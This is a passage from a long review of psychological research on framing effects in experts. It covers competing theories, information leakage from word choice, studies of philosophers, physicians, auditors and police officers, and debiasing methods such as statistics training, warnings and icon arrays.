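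If frames worked only through the order of reasons, fixing that order should have removed the effect. Wall and colleagues reply that people find it hard to suppress the order the frame suggests, so they may think of those reasons first regardless of what they type first. That is plausible, but then the experiments show only that arguing for an option makes people more likely to choose it. The evidence that frames work through the order of reasons still comes mainly from the thought lists.

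Query theory implies that experts will resist a frame when their knowledge, rather than the wording, determines which reasons they think of first. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, studied a comparable case in politics by describing a carbon fee included in a product's price as either a "tax" or an "offset." The label changed the order of Republicans' thoughts but not Democrats', presumably because Democrats already supported such fees under either name.

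### Which theory fits the experts?

The similar results for accountants and students don't help to choose between the three theories, because all three allow for framing effects in people who calculate well. The results for intelligence officers are more informative, because *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2014) reported larger framing effects in this group, which fuzzy-trace theory predicted and the other theories give no reason to expect. But the accountants, who were also experienced, showed no such increase.

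Query theory fits the physicians better because it can explain why the frame affected them in only two of Christensen's twelve cases, and why Roswarski's physicians ignored it when the patients were drug users. A doctor who already has a view starts from the same reasons whichever figures the report gives. However, this explanation came after the results, and neither study recorded what the physicians were thinking.

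The theories also imply different remedies. If prospect theory is right, experts should convert every report into a standard form before judging it, as numerate students seem to have done with exam scores. Tversky and Kahneman show how much this can help with a pair of choices they gave to 150 people:

| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gain $240 | 25% chance to gain $1,000 |
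| Second choice | Lose $750 | 75% chance to lose $1,000 |

Most people (73%) took the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined figures, everyone chose the better pair.

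For lung cancer, no standard way of reporting outcomes is obviously right. A hospital that reported only mortality rates would make its doctors consistent, but surgery would be less popular than if it had chosen survival rates.

Fuzzy-trace theory implies that more training in arithmetic won't help, and that reports should instead state both how many people live and how many die, so that readers see both gists. DeKay's complete descriptions, which did this, reduced the framing effect. Another approach is to treat the decision as a policy. Reyna reports that framing effects disappear when people learn that their choice will be repeated many times, because a gamble repeated often enough is almost certain to save some people. This could work for experts who make the same kind of decision every week, but not for someone facing a single disaster.

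According to query theory, experts can counter a frame by first considering the reasons for whichever option the wording makes less attractive. An expert who sees only one version must first work out which option that is. A simpler rule, such as always starting with the safer option, would probably leave the framing effect about as large as usual, as happened when Wall and colleagues' participants all argued in the same order.

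## Could it be reasonable for an expert to respond to the frame?

Responding to the frame can be reasonable if the expert can infer something from the wording that isn't in the numbers. A physician who hears that 90% of patients survive an operation may wonder why her colleague mentioned the survivors and not the deaths. An official who reads that a programme will save 200 people may take this to mean at least 200. If experts infer different things from the two frames, responding to them differently doesn't violate invariance. Some psychologists and philosophers also argue that a rational person can respond to a frame even when it contains no extra information. All of these defences are weaker when the speaker wants a particular decision and chooses the wording to get it.

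### What a choice of words reveals

*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other, and information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

The usual argument for invariance is that anything that follows from "90% survive" also follows from "10% die." In their 2008 chapter *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie accept this, but point out that a listener also knows which phrase the speaker used, and someone saying "90% survive" isn't equivalent to someone saying "10% die." If speakers tend to use the two phrases in different circumstances, the choice of phrase is evidence about the circumstances.

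Speakers seem more likely to mention whichever feature exceeds its usual or earlier level, which Sher and McKenzie call the reference point. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it started out full. This reference point, unlike the one in prospect theory, is a fact about the world that a listener can guess correctly or incorrectly.

To test speakers, Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had five black sides and one white side. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so surprising results were common. When black came up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

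In one experiment, researchers gave people a full glass and an empty one and asked them to pour water from one into the other. They then asked them to set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup." People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires showed that participants hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment, so listeners seem to pick up the hint in the wording without thinking about it.

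A short calculation shows how much a listener could learn in this way. Suppose that a colleague describes an unfamiliar operation that 90 of 100 patients survived, and that the listener thinks this result is equally likely to be better or worse than usual. The colleague chooses his words roughly as the die rollers did, mentioning survival for 80 of every 100 results that are better than usual and 40 of every 100 that are worse. A listener who hears "90% survived" should raise her estimate of the chance that the result is better than usual from 50% to 67% (80 out of 120). If she hears "10% died," she should lower it to 25% (20 out of 80).

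She then has good reason to rate the operation more highly in the survival frame. The theory doesn't specify by how much, and Sher and McKenzie claim only that the leaked information justifies the direction of the usual effect.

Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, tested whether these inferences can produce a framing effect on their own. One group read a description in one of two frames and estimated the reference point. A second group received those estimates and a complete description that favoured neither frame. The second group's ratings still differed depending on which frame the first group had read.

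People who are better at reading implications should also respond more to frames. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, which tested a total of 1,593 people with sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math," which seems to treat boys as the standard. In the first experiment, people who accepted the implied message had answered 80% of the questions correctly on a separate test of such inferences, compared with 70% for those who didn't. An expert who is good at reading what colleagues imply might therefore be more susceptible to framing.

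However, the text in that experiment described research that found no difference between girls and boys, so readers who concluded that boys were better had picked up an assumption that the evidence contradicted. Inferring a speaker's beliefs is useful only if the speaker has good grounds for them.

### Experts who know what is usual

The wording mattered in the calculation because the listener didn't know the usual survival rate. A surgeon who knows that 85% of patients usually survive can see that 90% is a good result, so she learns nothing more from her colleague's choice of words. The information leakage account therefore predicts that experts will respond less to frames, but only in subjects where they know what is normal.

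Leong found this pattern with descriptions of a basketball player and a medical treatment. People who knew more about basketball showed a smaller framing effect for the player, but not for the treatment. Unlike most comparisons between experts and laypeople, this one can separate knowledge of the subject from general ability, since people who were just more careful or numerate should have shown a smaller effect for both.

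Sher and McKenzie describe a similar result for judgments about evidence. People tested a rule such as "If someone has genotype A, they have personality X," where everyone has genotype A or B and personality X or Y. This is equivalent to "If someone has personality Y, they have genotype B." People thought the combination named in the rule was the stronger evidence for it, so their answers depended on the wording. This makes sense if people usually state rules in terms of rare things, because finding two rare things together is more informative than finding two common ones. The effect almost disappeared when the examples were familiar and the researchers reminded participants which events were rare.

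This explanation fits the Geneva doctors less well. They and the patients could both compare the new drug's result with the old drug's, yet both groups favoured the new drug more when the results were given as deaths. They may have inferred from the mortality figures that deaths mattered more than side effects, but that is a different inference from the one in the experiments with dice and cups.

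Sher and McKenzie also say they don't know whether leakage is important in risky choices such as the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, people read complete descriptions of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then described the programmes for an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If half the advisers prefer the sure programme, a committee member who reads "200 will be saved" can infer a 63% chance that the adviser who wrote it prefers that programme.

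The standard disease problem may reveal less or more than this experiment suggests, because participants tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, while the standard problem uses a single frame throughout. It also matters whether the adviser knows anything that the committee doesn't. If both have read the same figures, the committee learns about the adviser's attitude to risk from the adviser's preference, but nothing new about the epidemic.

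### "At least 200 will be saved"

A simpler explanation for the disease problem is that people read its numbers as minimums. Someone who says "I have $20" when a friend needs taxi fare may well have more. In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved," and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die."

On that reading, the sure programme saves between 200 and 600 people in the gain frame, but between 0 and 200 in the loss frame. The gamble saves 200 on average, as long as readers take its numbers as exact. The sure programme is then the better choice in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, which matches the usual pattern of choices.

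Mandel asked participants how they had understood the numbers, and most said they had read the number in the sure option as "at least". These people showed a framing effect, while those who had read the numbers as exact did not. 76% of participants chose the option that was better under their own reading. This is suggestive, but Mandel didn't assign people to readings, so the readings may not have caused the choices. Someone who prefers the sure programme for another reason might report "at least 200" to justify the choice.

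Adding the word "exactly" is a more direct test. The percentages who chose the sure programme in Mandel's experiment, as Simmons and Nelson report them, were:

| Wording | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |

The gap halved, but each group had only about 38 people, so the reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The effect stayed strong in Simmons and Nelson's larger replication. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn gives his class the problem every year with "exactly" in the text. Among 250 people over two years, 63% chose the sure programme in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame, a gap of 38 points.

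Reyna and colleagues reply that people who interpret the frames as equivalent still show framing effects. They cite a 2016 study by Chick, Reyna and Corbin, who trained participants to fill in whatever an incomplete description left out. The accountants in Reyna and colleagues' own study also responded to the frame after reading that every number was exact.

DeKay concludes that ambiguity in the sure option may be enough to produce a framing effect but doesn't seem to be necessary. A smaller effect remained when he used complete descriptions. Complete descriptions also seem to reduce the effect more reliably than the word "exactly," although both should remove the "at least" reading. Omitting half of the sure option's description therefore probably also matters for another reason, such as the contrast between "some" and "none" in fuzzy-trace theory.

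The "at least" reading also explains little about the Geneva doctors, because both drugs had figures of the same kind. A doctor who read the mortality rates as "at least 4%" and "at least 6%" would have no more reason to favour the new drug than a doctor who read the survival rates as "at least 96%" and "at least 94%".

### Experts with no settled preference

In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) defend responding to the frame without relying on what the words convey. They argue that invariance assumes complete preferences, meaning that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If she is exactly indifferent, a small improvement to either option should settle her choice. But someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 may be unable to choose between the hat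 and $15, and adding ten cents won't help. She is undecided about the hat's exact value rather than indifferent, and no rule of rationality requires her to be more precise.

The values of the physicians in the lung cancer experiment may not have determined whether surgery or radiation was better. A physician could be sure that dying during an operation is worse than dying three years later, but not know how much long-term survival would make up for the risk of surgery. If her values allow either treatment, she could choose surgery in one frame and radiation in the other without making a wrong choice.

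This defends each choice on its own, but a series of such choices can still leave the expert worse off. Suppose a hospital pharmacist can't rank drug B against drug A, even when A comes at a small discount. One report leads him to replace discounted A with B. A later report, in the other frame, leads him to replace B with A at full price. His values allow both changes, yet he is now paying more for the drug he started with. McKenzie and colleagues note that a rational account of such choices requires people to consider their earlier decisions. A pharmacist who simply follows each new frame doesn't do this, and he lets the writers of the reports decide which drug his patients receive.

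McKenzie and colleagues also question whether people accept invariance on reflection. They report recent findings that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that arguments for and against invariance have little effect on this view. This matters because Tversky and Kahneman's definition of equivalence depends on what people accept on reflection.

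The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects in his 2020 book *Frame It Again*. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his army, and would rather fail his army than murder his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that these preferences can be rational because each description draws attention to a real reason, and a rational person whose values conflict should be able to look at the decision in both ways.

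McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to Bermúdez's account, but they say that philosophers and economists have not settled how to choose rationally when values conflict. They add that he applies it to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and doesn't use it to explain simple risky-choice framing.

Agamemnon's case also differs from the medical ones. Anyone who reads that 90% of patients survive can work out that 10% die, but nobody could work out from the words "obeying Artemis" that the act is a killing. In Druckman's terms, Agamemnon's descriptions are closer to emphasis frames than to equivalence frames. If a rational person should look at a decision in both ways, a physician who has seen only survival rates should also think about the deaths before she chooses. Bermúdez's argument gives her no reason to follow whichever frame she happened to receive.

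### Speakers who want a particular decision

In most framing experiments, the researcher assigns the frame at random, so it carries no information about the treatment or programme. Participants who treat the frame as a hint are mistaken, but the same habit may be useful in conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion in which two identical tabletops seem to have different shapes because the visual system interprets a flat drawing as a scene with depth.

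People may respond to a frame even when they are told it was chosen at random. Leong asked 439 students to rate a basketball player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrase, and others that a computer had picked it at random. Students rated the player more highly when they read about the shots he made, and the effect didn't differ significantly between the recruiter and the computer (p = 0.50). However, with about 110 students in each of the four groups, the experiment was probably too small to detect a halving of the effect.

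Leong then tried a shopping scenario in which a friend describes ground beef as "85% lean" or "15% fat." For some of the 436 students, a tear in the label had removed the other description, so the friend's choice of words revealed little. Again, the tear made no detectable difference.

Sher and McKenzie had suggested why such explanations might fail. Someone may know that a woman's faint smile comes from a nervous disorder and still get the impression that she is happy. This helps explain why people keep responding to an uninformative frame, but it doesn't make the response reasonable. A recruiter who knows that a computer chose the phrase at random has no reason to value the player more.

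People are better at ignoring a frame when they can see that the speaker is working against them. In another of Leong's experiments, 73 pairs of students played a game with two cups of water. The speaker saw both cups and told the listener either how full or how empty one of them was. The listener then guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other, which stayed hidden. In the first 16 rounds, both players earned a point if the listener guessed correctly. Listeners guessed "fuller" 76% of the time after a "full" message and 33% of the time after an "empty" one. In the next 16 rounds, the speaker earned a point only if the listener guessed wrong, and listeners guessed "fuller" 51% of the time after a "full" message and 50% after an "empty" one. Speakers also stopped choosing their words according to which cup was fuller.

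The game made it unusually easy to learn this, because listeners found out after every round whether they had been right and knew that the speaker profited from their mistakes. The pattern in the cooperative rounds may also be partly due to how Leong phrased the question. When he asked another 49 pairs about the hidden cup instead, they were as likely to settle on the opposite code as on the usual one.

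*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people in total, in which the same option could be described as, for example, a 90% chance of winning or a 10% chance of losing. The framing effect was consistently smaller when the speaker and listener were competitors. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame reduced the effect only sometimes. People therefore seem to discount a rival's wording more readily than wording the speaker did not freely choose.

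Experts rarely get their information from open rivals, though. A drug company's representative may want patients to recover and also want the physician to prescribe the company's drug. Speakers like this can tell which frame will help them. Sher and McKenzie asked people to persuade someone to choose a programme in the disease problem. People promoting the sure programme were more likely to write about lives saved than people promoting the gamble.

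The earlier calculation shows how a speaker's interest changes what a listener should infer. The listener again starts with a 50% chance that the result is better than usual:

| How often the colleague mentions survival | Chance after "90% survived" | Chance after "10% died" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of better results, 40% of worse ones | 67% | 25% |
| 95% of better results, 90% of worse ones | 51% | 33% |
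| Always | 50% | He never says this |

If the colleague always mentions survival, the listener learns nothing from his choice of words and should stay at 50%. If she assumes he is an ordinary speaker and moves to 67%, his true statement has misled her. Information leakage can still explain her shift, but it no longer justifies it. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic, not an experiment, and it assumes that she knows, or should suspect, how he chooses his words.

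When a speaker can omit figures as well as reword them, a favourable description may even be a reason for doubt. A company whose drug cut deaths from 60% to 40% would have good reason to print both rates. A physician who reads only that the drug cut deaths by a third might therefore suspect that few patients die without it.

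## Do training, reflection or warnings reduce the effect?

Training and reflection have done little to reduce framing effects in experts. Pictures and complete figures have worked better, although the evidence comes mostly from small studies of hypothetical decisions. Warnings and lists of reasons have had some success, but the evidence for them is limited.

### Philosophers who know about framing

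If careful thought protects anyone from framing, it should protect philosophers. They study logic and spend much of their time asking whether two cases differ in any way that matters, and many have read about the disease problem. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compares 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (94% had PhDs) to 921 academics from other fields.

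Each participant answered two problems, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. One problem was in the gain frame and the other in the loss frame, in random order. These percentages chose the gamble in whichever problem came first:

| | "Saved" | "Die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

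The frame had a somewhat larger effect on the philosophers, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.41). Assuming each group was split evenly between the frames, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an effect about 3 points smaller in philosophers to one about 17 points larger. This rules out a large benefit from philosophical training, at least on problems like these. The effects in both groups (d of about 1.1 and 1.0) were also larger than the 0.6 typical of large replications.

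Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments against their first reaction and thinking about "different ways of describing the case." These participants had to wait 15 seconds after each scenario before the question appeared, and could then take as long as they liked. The median time on the first problem rose from 45 seconds to 77, but the framing effect did not shrink. With nearly 1,400 participants, the researchers would very probably have noticed if reflection had halved the effect.

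The participants do seem to have paid attention to the instructions. They also judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by causing the death of one. In one version, the person flips a switch to send the boxcar towards the victim, and in the other, the person pushes or drops the victim into its path. Of those who had been asked to reflect, 39% gave both acts the same moral rating, compared with 54% of the rest. So being asked to reflect changed people's moral views, but it didn't make those views depend less on which version came first.

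Knowing about framing didn't reduce the effect either. Among the philosophers, the 62% who said they were familiar with framing effects and loss aversion were no less affected than their colleagues. The same was true of the 13% who considered themselves experts, but that group had only about 65 people, too few to reliably detect even a halving of the effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the results surprised them, and they are still inclined to think that framing has little influence on people at some higher level of expertise. A weakness of their test is that they asked participants to consider other descriptions but didn't make them write one down. A philosopher who read that 200 of the 800 people would be saved may have spent the 15 seconds thinking about the ethics of gambling with lives, without restating the outcome as 600 deaths.

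### Seeing the other version second

The second problem put the opposite frame in front of everyone. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that answers to it were closer to an even split than answers to the first. Their odds ratios imply roughly these percentages choosing the gamble, for philosophers and other academics combined:

| Order of frames | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved," then "die" | 39% | 61% |
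| "Die," then "saved" | 82% | 59% |

About 82% of the people in the top row would have gambled once they read about deaths if the first problem had not affected their answers, and 39% would have if they had all repeated their first answer. The actual figure is about halfway between. The new frame made people more likely to gamble, but remembering their first choice reduced the shift.

By the second problem, the two groups were choosing the gamble equally often, about 60% of the time. That is also the average of 39% and 82%, so these people may be blending their reactions to each description, like the Geneva doctors who saw several formats. This may not be a cure, since the blend isn't necessarily what they would have chosen if they had thought the problem through without any frame.

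Schwitzgebel and Cushman also use the second answers as evidence against Mandel's "at least" theory. The wording was the same whether it came first or second, so on that theory it should have had the same effect both times. I find this only moderately persuasive, because someone who reads the number as a minimum may still want to look consistent.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, separate the influence of the first frame from the wish to be consistent. They measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much people enjoy and seek out hard thinking. In their first study, 365 Princeton students answered up to seven framing problems, each in one frame only. On average, 63% of a student's answers went in the direction the frame favoured, compared with the 50% expected if frames had no influence. The correlation between this percentage and need for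 cognition was 0.02, so students who most enjoyed hard thinking followed the frame about as often as the others.

In the second study, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. On the version they saw first, 25% gambled in the gain frame and 57% in the loss frame. Need for cognition again made no difference to these first answers, but 79% of the students who scored above the median on it gave the same answer both times, compared with 65% of those below.

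The thoughtful students had noticed that the two problems were the same, and most of them then stuck with an answer that the first frame had influenced. LeBoeuf and Shafir argue that this resolves some of the disagreement in earlier research. Studies that showed people both frames concluded that able or thoughtful people resist framing, but these people may only be better at recognising a problem they have seen before. That advantage seems to depend on timing, since need for cognition didn't predict who answered consistently in another experiment LeBoeuf and Shafir describe, where the two frames were shown a week apart.

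The timing of the second frame therefore matters. A physician who decides after reading only the survival rates may simply defend her decision when she later sees the mortality rates. She would probably do better to see both before forming a view.

Reflecting for much longer may also help a little. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe a 1997 experiment in which people had to spend 50 minutes on a problem, longer than most experts can give to each judgment, and give reasons for their choice. The framing effect shrank, but an 18-point gap remained for the disease problem.

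### Teaching people to calculate

Analytical thinking seems to reduce the framing effect in some problems. Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, gave people choices about money. In one, a person who has just received $150 chooses between a sure gain of $270 and a 90% chance of gaining $300. In another, a person who has received $450 chooses between a sure loss of $30 and a 10% chance of losing $300. In both cases, the safe option leaves the person with $420, and the gamble gives them a 90% chance of ending with $450 and a 10% chance of ending with $150.

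In the first experiment, 120 students and 120 older adults (average age 74) did another task after every four choices. Some did calculations, such as finding 20% of $200, and the rest tried to remember the amounts they had started with. The framing effect was smaller among those who did the calculations. In the second experiment, with 272 participants, the effect was smaller among people told to "think like a scientist" than among people told to follow their gut reactions.

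The second comparison is hard to interpret because telling people to trust their gut may have increased the effect. The first is more convincing, but the sums were fresh in people's minds and used the same numbers as the choices. Calculation also helps more with money problems than with the disease problem, because adding the award to the gain or loss expresses both versions as the amount the person ends up with.

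A course in statistics might also reduce the framing effect among doctors. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020), in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, tested second-year medical students and second-year residents in Argentina before and after a compulsory course covering probability, sampling and effect size. The course lasted a semester for students and two months for residents. Complete answers came from 79 students and 93 residents.

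For most questions, Borracci and colleagues divided each group at random between two wordings. The attribute question was about a drug's effect and the goal question about a healthy diet. Number-size framing tested whether a step from 1 to 2 feels larger than a step from 101 to 102, and pseudo-certainty whether eliminating one risk appeals more than an equal reduction in overall risk. The last question stated the protection from a vaccine as a probability or as raw data. These are the sizes of the effects (Cohen's d, without its sign):

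| Kind of framing | Students before | Students after | Residents before | Residents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Goal | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Number-size | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Pseudo-certainty | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Probability or raw data | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Attribute framing, which includes survival and mortality rates, was among the hardest to reduce. The effect barely changed among the students and grew among the residents.

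With only about 40 to 47 people per wording, chance could easily produce a change of up to roughly 0.6 in either direction. The changes in the table are clearly larger than that only for goal framing among the residents and the vaccine question among the students, where the effect seems to have reversed. A better grasp of statistics should make an effect disappear, so these reversals are more likely to be noise than a benefit of the course.

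Everyone also answered both versions of a disease problem about H1N1 influenza. Before the course, students were 14 percentage points more likely to gamble in the loss frame than in the gain frame. Afterwards, they were 4 points less likely. The residents' gap changed little, from 13 points to 12. When we compare the two frames directly, the students' framing effect before the course was not significant (odds ratio 1.84, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.65), so there was little reliable evidence of an effect for the course to remove. Borracci and colleagues count the students' result as a success, based on tests of whether the answers within each frame differed from an even split.

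The course did substantially improve answers to one question, which asked whether a large or a small hospital would record more of a certain kind of unusual result. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. The share of students who knew this rose from 22% to 61%, and the share of residents from 16% to 26%. A statistics course can teach the correct answer to this question. But a positive and a negative description of a drug are both correct, and learning to convert one into the other doesn't show a doctor how good the drug is.

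Borracci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so any improvement could have come from answering the same questionnaire twice. Because the answers were anonymous, they couldn't follow individual students. They also didn't retest the students months later, so any gains may have faded by the time the students were treating patients.

### Warnings, lists and ratings

Unlike general knowledge of framing, a warning at the moment of decision alerts readers that the wording in front of them may be misleading. *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids* reports an experiment using an audit task and a decision aid, a tool that helps with the judgment. Both weak and strong warnings reduced the effect of positive and negative framing on people's reliance on the aid.

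This result is better than we would expect from the philosophers' familiarity with framing. Perhaps they knew about the effect but didn't think of it at the right time. However, a warning gives no guidance on how far to correct. Someone who reads a favourable description and a warning may end up too sceptical, and an experiment that measures only the gap between frames can't distinguish a good correction from an excessive one.

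Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three imaginary medical decisions. Some of the students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The frame affected choices in two of the three cases among students who made no list, but had no significant effect in those two cases among students who made one.

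If the students were divided evenly, only about 25 of the list-makers saw each frame. With groups that small, a study would miss a typical 25-point effect more often than not, so the lists may have reduced the effect without removing it. In Wall and colleagues' much larger experiments, typing out arguments for both options didn't remove the effect. Those experiments didn't ask for disadvantages, though, and that may be the important difference, because a reader who has seen only survival rates has to mention the deaths to list the drawbacks of surgery.

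Two studies tried related methods on accountants. Auditors judge a client's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and theft, and then decide how much of the client's records to check directly. In *Debiasing Framing Effects in Auditors' Internal Control Judgments and Testing Decisions*, Emby and Finley (1997) gave practising auditors from two of the six largest accounting firms a description of a hypothetical client's inventory controls. Some judged how risky the controls were and others judged how strong they were, from the same evidence. The wording of the question significantly affected auditors who made their judgment immediately, and had a significantly smaller effect on auditors who first rated each piece of evidence.

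Emby and Finley conclude that the bias is easy to produce in auditing but not robust, and that auditors may already avoid it if they normally assess evidence item by item. This is one of the more encouraging results for professionals, because the remedy takes little effort and fits the job. It probably works because auditors decide how much each fact matters before they have to sum up the whole system under one label.

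Chung (1997), in *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment*, used a similar case with 139 Australian accountants with an average of 14 months' audit experience. Before reading the file, half of them listed situations that would make a control system good and situations that would make it bad. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 3.41 when the question was about risk and 3.45 when it was about strength (with one scale reversed to make the two comparable). There was no framing effect, so the study could not show whether listing such situations reduces it.

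The lists still influenced the ratings. Accountants who wrote them judged the controls more harshly (3.26 against 3.58), and the arguments they wrote first affected their ratings more than those they wrote second. That fits query theory, but it also means a list can replace the effect of wording with an effect of the order in which people write their arguments. An organisation that told its staff always to begin with the advantages would introduce a new bias.

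### Pictures that show both outcomes

Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013), in *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, tested a remedy that requires no effort from the reader. They recruited 60 senior police officers, averaging 16 years' service, from a graduate programme at Cambridge. The officers read about a fictitious technique for predicting which known terror suspects would carry out an attack. In the positive version, the technique had correctly identified 91 of 100 suspects who went on to attack, and in the negative version, it had failed to identify 9 of 100.

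Every officer saw both versions, a week apart, with the first set of results attributed to one country and the second to another. Half of them read the numbers. The other half saw an icon array, a grid of 100 circles in which the colour showed how many attackers the technique had caught and how many it had missed. These percentages gave the same answer in both weeks:

| | Numbers | Icon array |
|---|---|---|
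| Rating of the technique's accuracy | 37% | 90% |
| Whether to recommend it to the government | 43% | 90% |

Officers who read numbers were significantly more likely to recommend the technique in the positive version (d = 0.89), but the frame made almost no difference among those who saw the grid (d = 0.11). Officers who saw the grid were also more confident in their recommendations (5.7 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale).

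These are large differences for a sample of 60, but the comparison favours the picture in two ways. Officers who saw a nearly identical grid a week later may have recognised it and repeated their answer. The grid also shows both successes and failures in each version, whereas each sentence mentions only one of them. The benefit may therefore come from showing both outcomes, as it seemed to in DeKay's experiments with fuller wording, and have little to do with the use of a picture.

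Garcia-Retamero and Dhami addressed the first concern in a pilot study of 64 students, each of whom took part only once. The framing effect again disappeared with the grid. Students who read numbers instead were given both the success and failure figures, but they still rated the technique as more accurate when the successes came first (3.40) than when the failures did (3.01). This suggests that the grid does more than give readers both figures, perhaps because it shows both outcomes at once and neither has to come first. However, each group probably had only about 16 students.

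*Is a picture worth a thousand words* (2013) tested combinations of words and pictures in attribute framing. When the text gave both the positive and the negative outcome, adding a picture of only one outcome reduced the framing effect, and adding a picture of both eliminated it. Combining complete information with pictures seems to work better than using either alone.

These results don't show that the officers with the grid made better recommendations. The grid made them consistent and more confident, but they still didn't know how many suspects the technique wrongly flags, because no version of the report gave that figure. A technique that catches 91 of 100 attackers is of little use if it also flags thousands of suspects who would never have attacked anyone.

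### Advice from someone the reader trusts

Experts can also ask someone else for advice. In 2001, Druckman tested whether advice reduces the framing effect by labelling the programmes in the disease problem as the Democrats' and the Republicans'. People who could follow their own party were much less affected by the frame.

A party label is new information, so this experiment doesn't show that people became better at recognising equivalent descriptions. The label gave them another reason to choose, much as Roswarski's physicians may have relied more on their attitude towards the patients than on the wording. Advice is a better safeguard against framing when the adviser has seen the facts in a different form. If a hospital's senior surgeon formed her opinion from the same survival rates that her colleagues are reading, her advice will pass the frame's influence on to them.

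### Changing the reader or changing the report

Garcia-Retamero and Dhami point out that most remedies require effort from the decision maker, while a picture improves the information they work with. Researchers have tried both approaches on professionals. A reflection prompt did not reduce the effect in philosophers, and a statistics course had no clear benefit for residents, but rating the evidence helped auditors. A grid of circles reduced the effect in police officers. Four studies with such different problems can't establish that one approach is better, but the grid had the strongest result and required no training.

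The professionals in these studies all judged invented cases, so it is unclear whether any of the remedies would change a decision at work. It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Borracci and colleagues repeated their questionnaire after the course but did not follow up later, and the prompts, lists and ratings came immediately before the judgments they were meant to improve. Officers in the police study saw the two frames a week apart, but they had the grid in front of them both times, so the gap did not test whether the grid's effect lasted.

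Whether a remedy lasts matters more when it changes the decision maker than when it changes how information is presented. A doctor may have to remember a lesson about framing years later, but a table that gives both survival and mortality works whenever it is used. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that it might work better to change how choices are presented, or to train people with feedback and support from others. Leong's game with the cups, in which listeners got feedback after every round, gives some reason to take the suggestion about feedback seriously.

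Changing the report is difficult because someone else usually writes it. A drug company that benefits from quoting a relative risk reduction has little reason to add a grid showing how few patients the drug helps. Journals, regulators and employers can insist on complete figures, but where they don't, the reader has to work out the missing ones. The evidence from philosophers suggests that inviting experts to consider other descriptions isn't enough to make them do it, so an organisation that wants them to should probably require them to write down a second description before they decide.

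## Does being accountable for the decision reduce the effect?

Asking people to explain their choices has not reliably made them less susceptible to framing. Accountability improves some other kinds of judgment, but only under fairly specific conditions that few framing experiments have met. Elected politicians, who have to answer to the public, show strong framing effects.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study reflected on their answers without this expectation, but most experts have it at work. A physician may have to explain a death to colleagues, and an auditor signs an opinion that a court may later examine. Framing experiments usually remove this pressure, so if accountability reduces framing effects, the experiments overestimate how much framing affects experts' decisions at work.

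### When accountability improves judgment

In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people don't know their audience's views, learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify themselves, and expect the audience to judge how they reached the decision more than how it turned out.

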